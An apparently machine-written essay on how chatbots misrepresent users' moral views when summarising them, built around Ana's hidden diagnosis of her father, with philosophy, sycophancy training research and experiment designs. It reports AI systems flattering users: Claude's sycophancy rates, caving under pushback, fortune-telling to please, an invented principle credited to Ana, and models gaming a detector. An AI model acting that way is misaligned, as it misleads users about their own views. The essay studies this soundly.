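Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that someone can act rightly in such a conflict and still have something to regret. In *Ethical consistency* (1965), he compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. When people discover that two of their beliefs can't both be true and give one up, the rejected belief normally stops mattering to them. A desire they decide against may persist as regret for what they missed. Williams thought moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire in this respect, because a duty that someone has rightly decided against can still trouble them.

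Williams's example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail for Troy. As commander he ought to further the expedition, and as a father he ought not to kill his child. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, explains that for Williams such conflicts come from the world rather than from logic. If no goddess had been holding up the fleet, Agamemnon could have met both obligations. Ana's conflict has the same form if she kept quiet to spare her father distress:

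1. Ana ought to be honest with her father.
2. Ana ought to spare him distress.
3. She can't do both.

Two common principles make these claims contradictory. Under the agglomeration principle, anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, so Ana ought to be honest with her father and spare him distress. Under the principle that "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and Ana can't do both, so it is false that she ought to. Williams gave up agglomeration because a person in this position doesn't think he ought to do both things: "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them."

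Beirlaen thinks that refusing ever to combine duties goes too far. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to do alternative service, which requires combining the two duties. Beirlaen would let people combine duties only when they can fulfil both.

Summarisers could use the same rule. "Compassionate honesty" combines two of Ana's duties into one. That does no harm when she can tell the truth kindly, as she presumably can about most things. But she thought she couldn't do that with her father, and the phrase hides that she had to choose between the two duties.

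The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) attributes to Williams the more general view that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture. *Williams on ethics knowledge and reflection* gives as part of the reason that theories aim to eliminate conflict, while people's motivations can easily conflict. We can object to what the chatbot did without accepting this view, because someone who believes that a good theory could resolve every moral conflict can still agree that Ana hasn't found one yet.

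Other philosophers doubt that Ana has anything to regret if she did what she should. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why someone should feel regret over a reason that was outweighed. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, challenges the usual explanations for such feelings, such as that they show commitment to a good the person couldn't serve, or that a healthy moral education naturally produces them. It concludes that a truly admirable person would not have them. Williams also held that what people feel has a good deal to do with whether they are admirable, but he saw this as a reason to take the feelings seriously.

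This dispute is about whether Ana *should* feel bad, and a summary only has to report that she does. If the critics are right, she would be better off without the feeling, but she can hardly examine it if the summary leaves it out. The summary shouldn't assume that Williams is right either. Ana may regret a lie that she would tell again, she may be starting to doubt her verdict, or she may just miss her father.

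The answer affects what Ana does next. On Williams's account, as Fives describes it, guilt can direct people towards those they have wronged, who may demand some repair. Ana can no longer make amends to her father, but she could tell her brother what she did, or be more open with the next relative who falls ill. If she accepts a principle under which she wronged nobody, she has no reason to do either as a form of repair.

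### Whether a good fit adds support

A coherent statement also makes a view look better supported than it may be. In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that agreement between someone's judgments and principles isn't enough to justify either, because a person who starts from bad judgments can end up with judgments that are consistent but still bad. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had earlier made a similar point using the gambler's fallacy. People who expect tails after a run of heads may also accept the principle that such a run makes tails more likely, and their judgments and principle then fit perfectly. Similarly, if Ana kept quiet mainly because she dreaded the conversation, "Care decides when truth is told" would fit her verdict just as well.

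Beisbart and Brun reply that reflective equilibrium requires more than coherence. They accept that coherence can't create credibility and say it can only increase the credibility some commitments already have on their own. Knowledge from outside the topic also matters. For example, probability theory gives the gambler a reason to drop the fallacy. For Ana, this might be the research on self-serving memory that Giubilini and colleagues cite, which gives her a reason to check whether her father was as unwilling to hear bad news as she remembers.

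This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't justify the chatbot's reply. Knight describes a requirement that the philosopher Norman Daniels added to prevent circular support. Any background theory used to support a moral principle needs some grounds beyond the judgments that the principle already fits. The chatbot's reply is similarly circular. Its only support for the principle is Ana's verdict on herself, so although the principle seems to confirm that verdict, it gives her no new reason to believe it.

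Leaving out bad judgments would avoid making them look better than they are. Some philosophers want to admit only justified judgments to reflective equilibrium, a requirement that Knight doubts. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reply that the process itself should determine which judgments are justified. Screening out unjustified judgments would do more damage in a restatement. Someone who had said something prejudiced would get back a more flattering account of their views, and neither they nor any other reader could challenge the prejudice.

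Screening out hesitant judgments has a similar problem. Knight imagines a person with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in these values. A summary of only that person's firm convictions would be shorter and more consistent, but it would omit the values most likely to change their mind.

A partial defence of tidying is that a prejudice is easier to criticise once someone has stated it plainly. Ana can also test "Care decides when truth is told" on other cases more easily than a vague sense that she had been right, though the test only works if she still considers the awkward cases.

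### Describing a view and making up one's mind

These arguments mostly depend on Ana already having a view for the summary to match. Charles Taylor argued in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that people often have only an inarticulate sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words partly shapes it. Whether Ana calls her silence mercy or cowardice may change how she feels about it and what she remembers of her father's last months. No neutral transcript of her values exists, because even her own words were an attempt to formulate them.

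Even if Taylor is right that every statement of a view changes it, a developer can't assume that a more coherent statement is no worse than any other. Taylor also held that some formulations are more faithful than others and that people can distort what matters to them by describing it badly. Giubilini and colleagues, who likewise think that choices and circumstances help to create a person's values, suggest that the self is still relatively stable in the short and medium term. A summary can therefore get Ana wrong within one conversation. She said that withholding a diagnosis is lying, so a summary that implies the opposite would be unfaithful.

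If anything, the argument makes developers more responsible. If software could copy views neutrally, developers would only have to prevent errors. Since the wording may influence what Ana comes to value, they also have to consider which values it encourages and whether she can object. A friend who suggested the word "mercy" would have a similar responsibility towards one person, but developers have it towards everyone who uses their software, and Russo and colleagues found that the values in models' output tend to come from a small set.

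It also matters whether Ana, in accepting a summary, is reporting her attitudes or making up her mind, a distinction Richard Moran draws in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). People who report a belief in Moran's sense treat it as a fact about themselves and look for evidence of it, as a biographer would, while people making up their minds think about the subject itself. Moran describes a person in therapy who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone, but who may not conclude that she was betrayed when she considers what that person did.

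Ana could accept "care decides when truth is told" as a report or as a decision. As a report, it describes how she has judged so far, and what she said about her brother is evidence against it. As a decision, it commits her to letting care settle such questions from now on. She then has to ask whether her father had a right to know, which evidence about her own habits can't answer.

If Ana was making up her mind, the summary was false when the chatbot wrote it and became true when she agreed to it. Giubilini and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with a similar worry about iSAGE, that the software might override people's authority over themselves and produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

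A defender of summaries can reply that people are often poor judges of their own values. The philosopher Quassim Cassam, whose work Giubilini and colleagues draw on, argues that we gain much of our self-knowledge by inferring it from our choices and feelings. Friends sometimes notice patterns that we miss, and a model's summary might reveal such patterns too. So an outside report could help Ana learn something true about herself that she wouldn't have discovered by thinking about honesty.

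A report that finds a pattern in someone's past choices can be worth having, but the pattern isn't a reason to continue it. A father who learns that he has always favoured his eldest child hasn't learned that he should. The iSAGE proposal comes close to blurring this distinction. Its sample answer starts from the values behind a person's past choices and predicts what such a person would probably decide now. If the user has asked for advice, they could easily mistake that prediction for a judgement about what they should do.

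### Offering coherence as a proposal

One possible standard would accept added coherence in a restatement on three conditions:

- the restatement marks it as a proposal;
- the person can see what accepting it would cost;
- the person could reject it.

The mark shows Ana that she is being asked to decide. The listed drawbacks show her what she would have to give up under each proposal. If care cancelled her duty, she has to stop calling her silence a lie. If care only outweighed it, she has to accept that she failed her father in one respect. A chatbot that listed drawbacks only for the unflattering proposal would comply with the wording of the standard and still take her side.

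Suppose Ana's aunt is angry that nobody told him, and Ana asks for the best version of her view to put in a letter. Ana knows she is getting an improved version, since she asked for one. She still needs to see its drawbacks, if only because her aunt remembers the row about the debts and will probably bring it up. The chatbot should also find out whether "best" means most persuasive or most defensible, because a defensible view has to deal with her brother, while a persuasive letter might leave him out.

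Even an improvement someone asked for can go too far. Beisbart and Brun point out that if people could revise their commitments without limit, they might change the subject. For example, a position on which promises have no force is not really a theory of promises. A letter arguing that dying people have no claim to the truth might defend Ana's silence well, but it would no longer be a version of her view. The mark also has to stay with the text, because the letter stops being a proposal if the software saves it to her user profile as a description of her beliefs.

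The standard tests only whether a restatement is faithful to the person, so a restatement of a bad view can meet it. A man who wants to disown his daughter for marrying outside his faith could ask for the best version of his position, and a chatbot could supply one that meets all three conditions. Kelly and McGrath's argument still applies, since organising a prejudice better doesn't make it more justified. The chatbot may have other reasons to raise objections, but those concern the daughter's interests and the quality of the man's reasons, not the faithfulness of the restatement.

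Suppose Ana asks only what she said, because she wants to think it over by herself. Even a clearly marked proposal would be out of place. Once she has read an attractive principle, she may start to adjust her other judgments to fit it, as people did in the lawsuit experiments, and she can't easily go back to how she saw things before. The standard as stated would allow such a proposal, so it should also require that the person wants one. The chatbot also shouldn't tell Ana that she has contradicted herself, since whether she has depends on what she meant by "wrong". It can put her claims side by side in her own words.

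The condition about rejection is the hardest to apply. In another invented example, Tomas has left a strict church and no longer trusts his own sense of right and wrong. He has stopped visiting his parents, and he asks a chatbot what he really believes he owes them. The chatbot offers a principle as a proposal, lists its drawbacks and asks whether he agrees. He can say no, but he would probably say yes to almost any confident answer, because he thinks his beliefs are facts that the chatbot can identify better than he can.

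A reject button alone doesn't give Tomas a real chance to turn down a proposed principle. The chatbot could offer a rival principle that fits his remarks equally well, which would at least show him that the first isn't the only possibility. Before suggesting anything, it could also ask what he would tell a friend in the same situation, which might give him a view of his own to compare with the proposals. Neither is certain to work, and if he seems ready to accept whatever comes first, the chatbot should probably not propose principles and just repeat back what he said.

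## Restating views faithfully and testing the result

A chatbot adds little if it only repeats Ana's sentences, but if it paraphrases them, it may make her views seem more consistent than they are. Counsellors face a similar problem because many of their clients have conflicting feelings, and counsellors have a technique for handling it.

### Stating both halves

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people who are unsure about changing a habit, such as heavy drinking. The counsellor regularly restates what the client seems to mean. A double-sided reflection states both sides of the client's ambivalence in one sentence, such as "Drinking helps you relax, and you're worried about what your children see." Counsellors usually learn to say "and" here, since "but" makes the first half sound like an obstacle. For Ana, the reflection would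 be "You think you were right to hide the diagnosis, and you still feel bad about it."

Motivational interviewing is meant to help people change, so counsellors often put the reason for changing last, expecting the client to keep talking about it. Nobody has a comparable goal for Ana. She may start to doubt her decision if the sentence ends with her bad feeling, or to defend it if the sentence ends with her being right. A chatbot has to pick one order, but researchers testing restatements could try both.

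The evidence for this technique is thin because most trials test the whole style of counselling. In 2015, Miller and Gary Rose reviewed studies of a related exercise in which people list the advantages and disadvantages of changing. They concluded that it tends to weaken commitment to change in people who are still undecided, and that it suits counsellors who want to stay neutral. Researchers at the University of Toronto built a chatbot that answered smokers with generated reflections. The smokers became more confident that they could quit, but so did smokers who used a version that only asked questions. These studies concerned habits, so they don't show how people respond when a model reflects both sides of a moral view.

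### Writing the restatement

A double-sided reflection handles one ambivalence, but a summary of several claims needs a few more rules. The most useful is to put the person's own words beside each claim, so that Ana can check it without relying on her memory. Yun and colleagues similarly added "evidence trails" to their map of people's conversations, leading back to the chats. But quotations don't show what a summary has left out, and they can make a weak inference look well founded. If Ana had said "I couldn't do that to him", a chatbot could print those words beside "care decides when truth is told", which would make the principle seem to be hers.

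The summary should also keep the strength of each claim by retaining phrases such as "probably", "I suppose" and "I still feel bad". Participants in the same study judged the model's imitations of them on strength as well as content, and accepted the imitations most readily when the model matched how strongly they would have said something.

When space is short, a summariser should first choose the claims that are in tension, then fill the remaining space. In the earlier example of 20 claims, choosing ten at random kept all three of the claims in tension about once in ten tries. Choosing those three first always keeps them and leaves room for seven others. The summary can then say that the person hasn't explained how the three fit together, which is safer than calling them contradictory.

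The model should visibly separate what it proposes from what the person said. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a chatbot displayed its understanding of the conversation and marked which details it had inferred and which it had assumed. People found that chatbot easier to use. The details concerned the context of a request rather than anyone's ethics, but the same labels would work for principles.

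Under these rules, and with some invented wording for Ana, the chatbot's reply might read:

> You said that "lying to people you love is wrong" and that withholding a diagnosis is "a kind of lying". You hid your father's terminal diagnosis from him. You think you were right to, and you still feel bad about it. You think your brother was wrong to hide his debts from the family.
>
> You haven't said how the first two claims fit with your view that you were right, whether hiding debts is also lying, or what the bad feeling is about.

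This version has no principle or praise. The chatbot could still add that the decision sounds painful. If she then asks for help fitting her claims together, it can offer at least two principles under a heading such as "Suggestions, not things you said".

A user profile should keep the same distinctions. Each entry could hold the claim, Ana's words and the date. It could also show whether she made the claim herself, the model inferred it, or she accepted it as a suggestion. With dates, the profile could record that she thought on Monday that she was right and on Thursday that she was wrong, without choosing between the two views.

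### Training Claude to flatter less

Formatting rules help only if the model follows them, and a model biased towards the user may still choose flattering quotations. Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance describes in detail how the company tried to reduce this bias. Anthropic filtered a million claude.ai conversations from March and April for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

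An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Roughly 1,100 relationship conversations were sycophantic, a third of the sycophantic total, so Anthropic worked on relationships first. Spirituality accounted for less than 5% of guidance conversations, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), which quotes a longer version of the study. In some of the spirituality cases, Claude played a fortune teller and predicted the outcome the user hoped for.

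Anthropic's post lists ethics as one of its nine domains but gives no sycophancy rate for it, and ThePrint's list has consumer questions instead of ethics. The researchers classified mixed conversations by their most prominent topic, so Ana's might have been counted under relationships. More likely, it would have been excluded, because she described her views and never asked what to do.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Part of this difference may come from the definition, because the grader counted giving way to a challenge as sycophancy, and Claude can only do that when a user challenges it. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. This difference in frequency alone explains little of the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations,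 though Anthropic suggests that it contributes. If pushback adds nine percentage points wherever it occurs, six more cases per hundred conversations would add about half a point, but the rate for relationships was 16 points above the overall rate. Anthropic also points out that Claude hears only one side of these stories, which seems a better explanation for the high rate.

To improve the next models, the researchers identified which kinds of pushback tended to produce sycophancy, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They then created fictional relationship scenarios based on these patterns. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

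Anthropic tested its new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and less often across guidance as a whole, and Claude Mythos Preview also improved.

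Anthropic doesn't claim that the invented scenarios caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and the researchers had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the scenarios for comparison. The grader was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and people checked only a small subset of its decisions. The test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so its rates describe hard cases rather than ordinary use.

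One of the published examples comes close to faithful restatement. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reminded the user of what they had said earlier and kept the messages separate from the thoughts, where a tidier answer would have merged them. However, a model could meet all of the grader's criteria without doing either.

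### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward itself. Their earlier theorem shows when training makes agreement more common, and they use it to work out the smallest correction that would prevent this. The corrected reward is

r − λA

where A is 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty λ is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If agreement has no advantage, λ is zero and training goes ahead as usual. In the earlier example, agreement earned a reward of 1, correction earned 0.5 and β was 1. The penalty is then 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal, so the model still agrees 40% of the time after training instead of 52%.

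The penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that already agrees too often will continue to. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the trained models that avoid this increase, theirs stays closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. They did not test the penalty, but they cite 2024 work in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophancy when choosing the best of several responses.

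The penalty would probably have no effect in Ana's case, because it applies only when the user's belief is false, and there is no answer key for whether she was right. A developer could extend it to contested beliefs, but then the model would also lose reward for agreeing with people who have good reasons. The penalty also requires a detector to measure A. Shapira and colleagues note that users often imply their stance or convey it through selective framing, which makes it hard to tell a neutral reply from a mild endorsement. A model in training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

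Even with a perfect detector, reducing agreement may not reduce tidying. In another version of the earlier example, one agreeing response in ten earned 3 and the other nine earned nothing. Suppose the rare response is an elegant theory on which the user was right all along. A penalty of 0.57 holds agreement at 40%, but it applies equally to every agreeing response, so the elegant theory still scores higher than the plainer ones.

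| | Agreeing responses | Responses with the elegant theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 4% |
| After training without the penalty | 54% | 37% |
| After training with the penalty | 40% | 28% |

A response can also make a person's views seem more coherent than they are without agreeing with the person. The summary "You believe in honesty, and you failed to live up to it with your father" doesn't flatter Ana and might well satisfy Anthropic's grader, but it leaves out her view that she was right. Training that rewards frankness could encourage summaries like this, because a blunt verdict sounds franker than an account of mixed feelings.

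A developer who wanted less tidying could penalise it directly. The theorem covers any feature of this kind, so the developer could define A as 1 whenever a summary leaves out a conflict that the person stated. A grader could check this by comparing the summary with the conversation, without the developer needing to know whether Ana was right. The same weakness remains, though, because a model might learn to mention a trivial conflict to satisfy the grader and still leave out the one that matters.

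### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. How models form a view of a user's values matters because this gives them a reason to form one.

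Under the new text, the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Ana never asked for a defence of what she did, so under this rule the model shouldn't give her one.

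The rules on memory are more relevant to tidying. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the August version, the model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred, and carry their corrections into later conversations. The first rule would apply to the principle that the chatbot attributed to Ana, but not to the accurate two-sentence summary that leaves out what she did for her father.

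One of the Spec's examples involves a rule and an exception, as Ana's story does. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight, so the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. It doesn't invent a principle that allows sweets whenever the user really wants them.

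Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on helping people reflect. It says the model can mention overlooked consequences or give the user a chance to think, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would conclude as "a decision the user has already made". The chatbot did roughly that to Ana when it described a principle she might have reached as one she already held. But the same passage also suggests pointing out when a harder choice better serves someone's "deeper commitments". To do that, a model first has to decide what those commitments are, and it might again decide that Ana's deeper commitment is to care.

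Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples are too easy to show what the model should do in difficult cases. The lava cake example may be one of them, since asking takes only a few seconds of the user's time and the cake isn't urgent. Asking Ana whether her father was a deliberate exception is more delicate, because she can't change what she did.

Anthropic's constitution calls for honesty and respect for the user's autonomy as well as avoiding sycophancy. The longer report on guidance, as ThePrint quotes it, compares good advice to that of a "thoughtful, well-informed friend" who is willing to push back and doesn't encourage more dependence than people want. The January 2026 constitution also forbids deliberately creating a false impression with selective but true statements. A misleading summary of Ana's ethics could consist entirely of such statements. But a model that leaves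 out her brother to save space, without trying to mislead anyone, could follow the letter of the rule and still make her look more consistent than she is.

Both companies describe these rules as aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. To find out whether a model restates people's views faithfully, someone has to test its summaries.

### Asking people whether they recognise themselves

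Qualitative researchers, who work mainly from interviews and observation, have long had to check whether they have understood people correctly. Many use member checking, in which they show participants a transcript or their interpretation of it and ask whether it is right. In their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba considered member checking the most important way to establish credibility.

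Member checking is good at catching wrong names, misunderstood events and missing context. It is a weaker test of whether a restatement is faithful, because participants may agree out of politeness, defer to an expert or forget what they said. Research on choice blindness suggests they may also accept a claim they never made. An objection doesn't always mean the restatement is wrong, since people sometimes reject an accurate description because it is unflattering.

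Researchers can reduce some of these problems by asking Ana to write down her claims, how sure she is of each and which ones trouble her before she sees the model's summary. They can then go through the summary one claim at a time and ask what is missing, instead of asking whether the whole sounds right. She could still miss something, so they also need a way to measure how carefully she is reading.

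### A blind choice and a delayed retest

One way to do this is to have each participant choose between three unlabelled summaries of their own views, in random order:

- a faithful version, with quotations, hedges and unresolved conflicts;
- a tidied version, which replaces the conflicts with a principle;
- a version with a planted change, identical to the faithful one except for one false claim.

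Ana's planted version might say that she thinks withholding a diagnosis is *not* lying. All three versions should be about the same length and equally warm, so that people aren't just choosing the shorter or kinder text. They should choose before reading any explanation from the model, unlike the participants in the study by Yun and colleagues.

The number of participants who choose the version with the planted change indicates how carefully the group checked the details. Suppose that, of 100 participants, 45 choose the tidied version, 32 the faithful one and 23 the planted one. The last two differ in only one claim, so people who don't notice the difference should split about evenly between them. If the 23 who chose the planted version didn't notice it, about 23 others probably chose the faithful version by luck, leaving only about nine who chose it because it was accurate. The tidied version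 got more than the 33 choices expected by chance, but many participants evidently weren't checking the details.

To separate flattery from tidying, the researchers could give half the participants a tidied version of their views that clears them and the other half one that blames them. For Ana, the first version would use the principle that care decides when to tell the truth, and the second would use the principle that hiding anything important from family is wrong. Participants' choices would then suggest whether they prefer a version because it flatters them or because it is tidier.

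| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People choose the tidied version only when it clears them | They like being told they were right |
| People choose the tidied version whether it clears or blames them | They like the clarity, or they recognise a principle they already held |
| People choose the faithful and planted versions equally often | They aren't noticing the details |
| People choose the faithful version and point out the planted change | Their approval is good evidence of fidelity |

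If someone prefers the tidied version, that choice alone doesn't show whether they already held its principle or just adopted it. The researchers could ask them what the principle implies about a new case, such as a sister who hides a gambling problem. They should also repeat the original questions a week or more later, without showing the summary. They need a comparison group that never saw a summary, because people change some of their answers anyway, as they did in the tablet surveys by Strandberg and colleagues.

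If people who read the tidied version move towards its principle and lose track of conflicts in their own views, while the comparison group doesn't, the summary has changed their views. The change isn't always harmful, since some people may have thought it over and found a better position. Asking people to explain any change would help show whether they did, although they might make up a reason afterwards.

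The planted change deceives participants, so they should learn about it soon after choosing, and no software should save the false version. Because this correction could affect what people say a week later, the delayed retest should use a separate group, with each person seeing only a faithful or a tidied summary. Those who read a tidied summary also need an explanation at the end, since it may have given them a flattering picture of something they did.

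Scorers should compare every summary with the conversation and with the list the person wrote beforehand. Two scorers can work independently, without knowing which version they are reading, and count additions, omissions, reversals and lost hedges separately. The chatbot's original reply to Ana has one addition (the principle about care), two omissions (her brother, and her claim that withholding a diagnosis is lying) and one lost hedge (her bad feeling). The word "thoughtful" is praise, which the fidelity measure doesn't cover, so scorers should record it in a separate column.

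Ana can do a simple version of this at home. Before asking the chatbot for a summary, she can write three or four sentences about what she thinks and what bothers her. Afterwards she can compare them with the summary and ask the chatbot which of her remarks fit it worst.

### Costs

The faithful restatement of Ana's views is 83 words long, while the chatbot's original sentence is 16. The restatement is also longer than her own account, so after such a short conversation it would make more sense to keep what she wrote. In longer conversations a faithful summary saves space, but it is still longer than a tidy one, and people may skim it. A model that reads a profile before every reply also has to process the extra text each time.

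People may like a faithful restatement less. When Röttger and colleagues selected versions of a model's text that distorted people's opinions less, people preferred the model's text less often. A company that trains on immediate approval would therefore have a reason to bring the distortion back. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update it described as overly flattering or agreeable. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it used feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. For restatements, that could mean asking people a month later whether a summary still seems right, which is slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up.

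A model that summarizes views faithfully can also challenge people who don't need it. Suppose 10 people in 100 have a real conflict in their views, and a model detects eight of them but also sees a conflict in nine of the other 90. More than half of the 17 people it questions would have to explain a problem that comes only from loose wording. According to 日本時事新聞, the new Model Spec warns against turning requests for help into unwanted lectures, and three open questions about a dead father could feel like one. Someone who has just come home from the funeral may want only the double-sided sentence, or no summary at all. The chatbot can leave the questions out until the person wants them, as long as it doesn't add a principle in their place.
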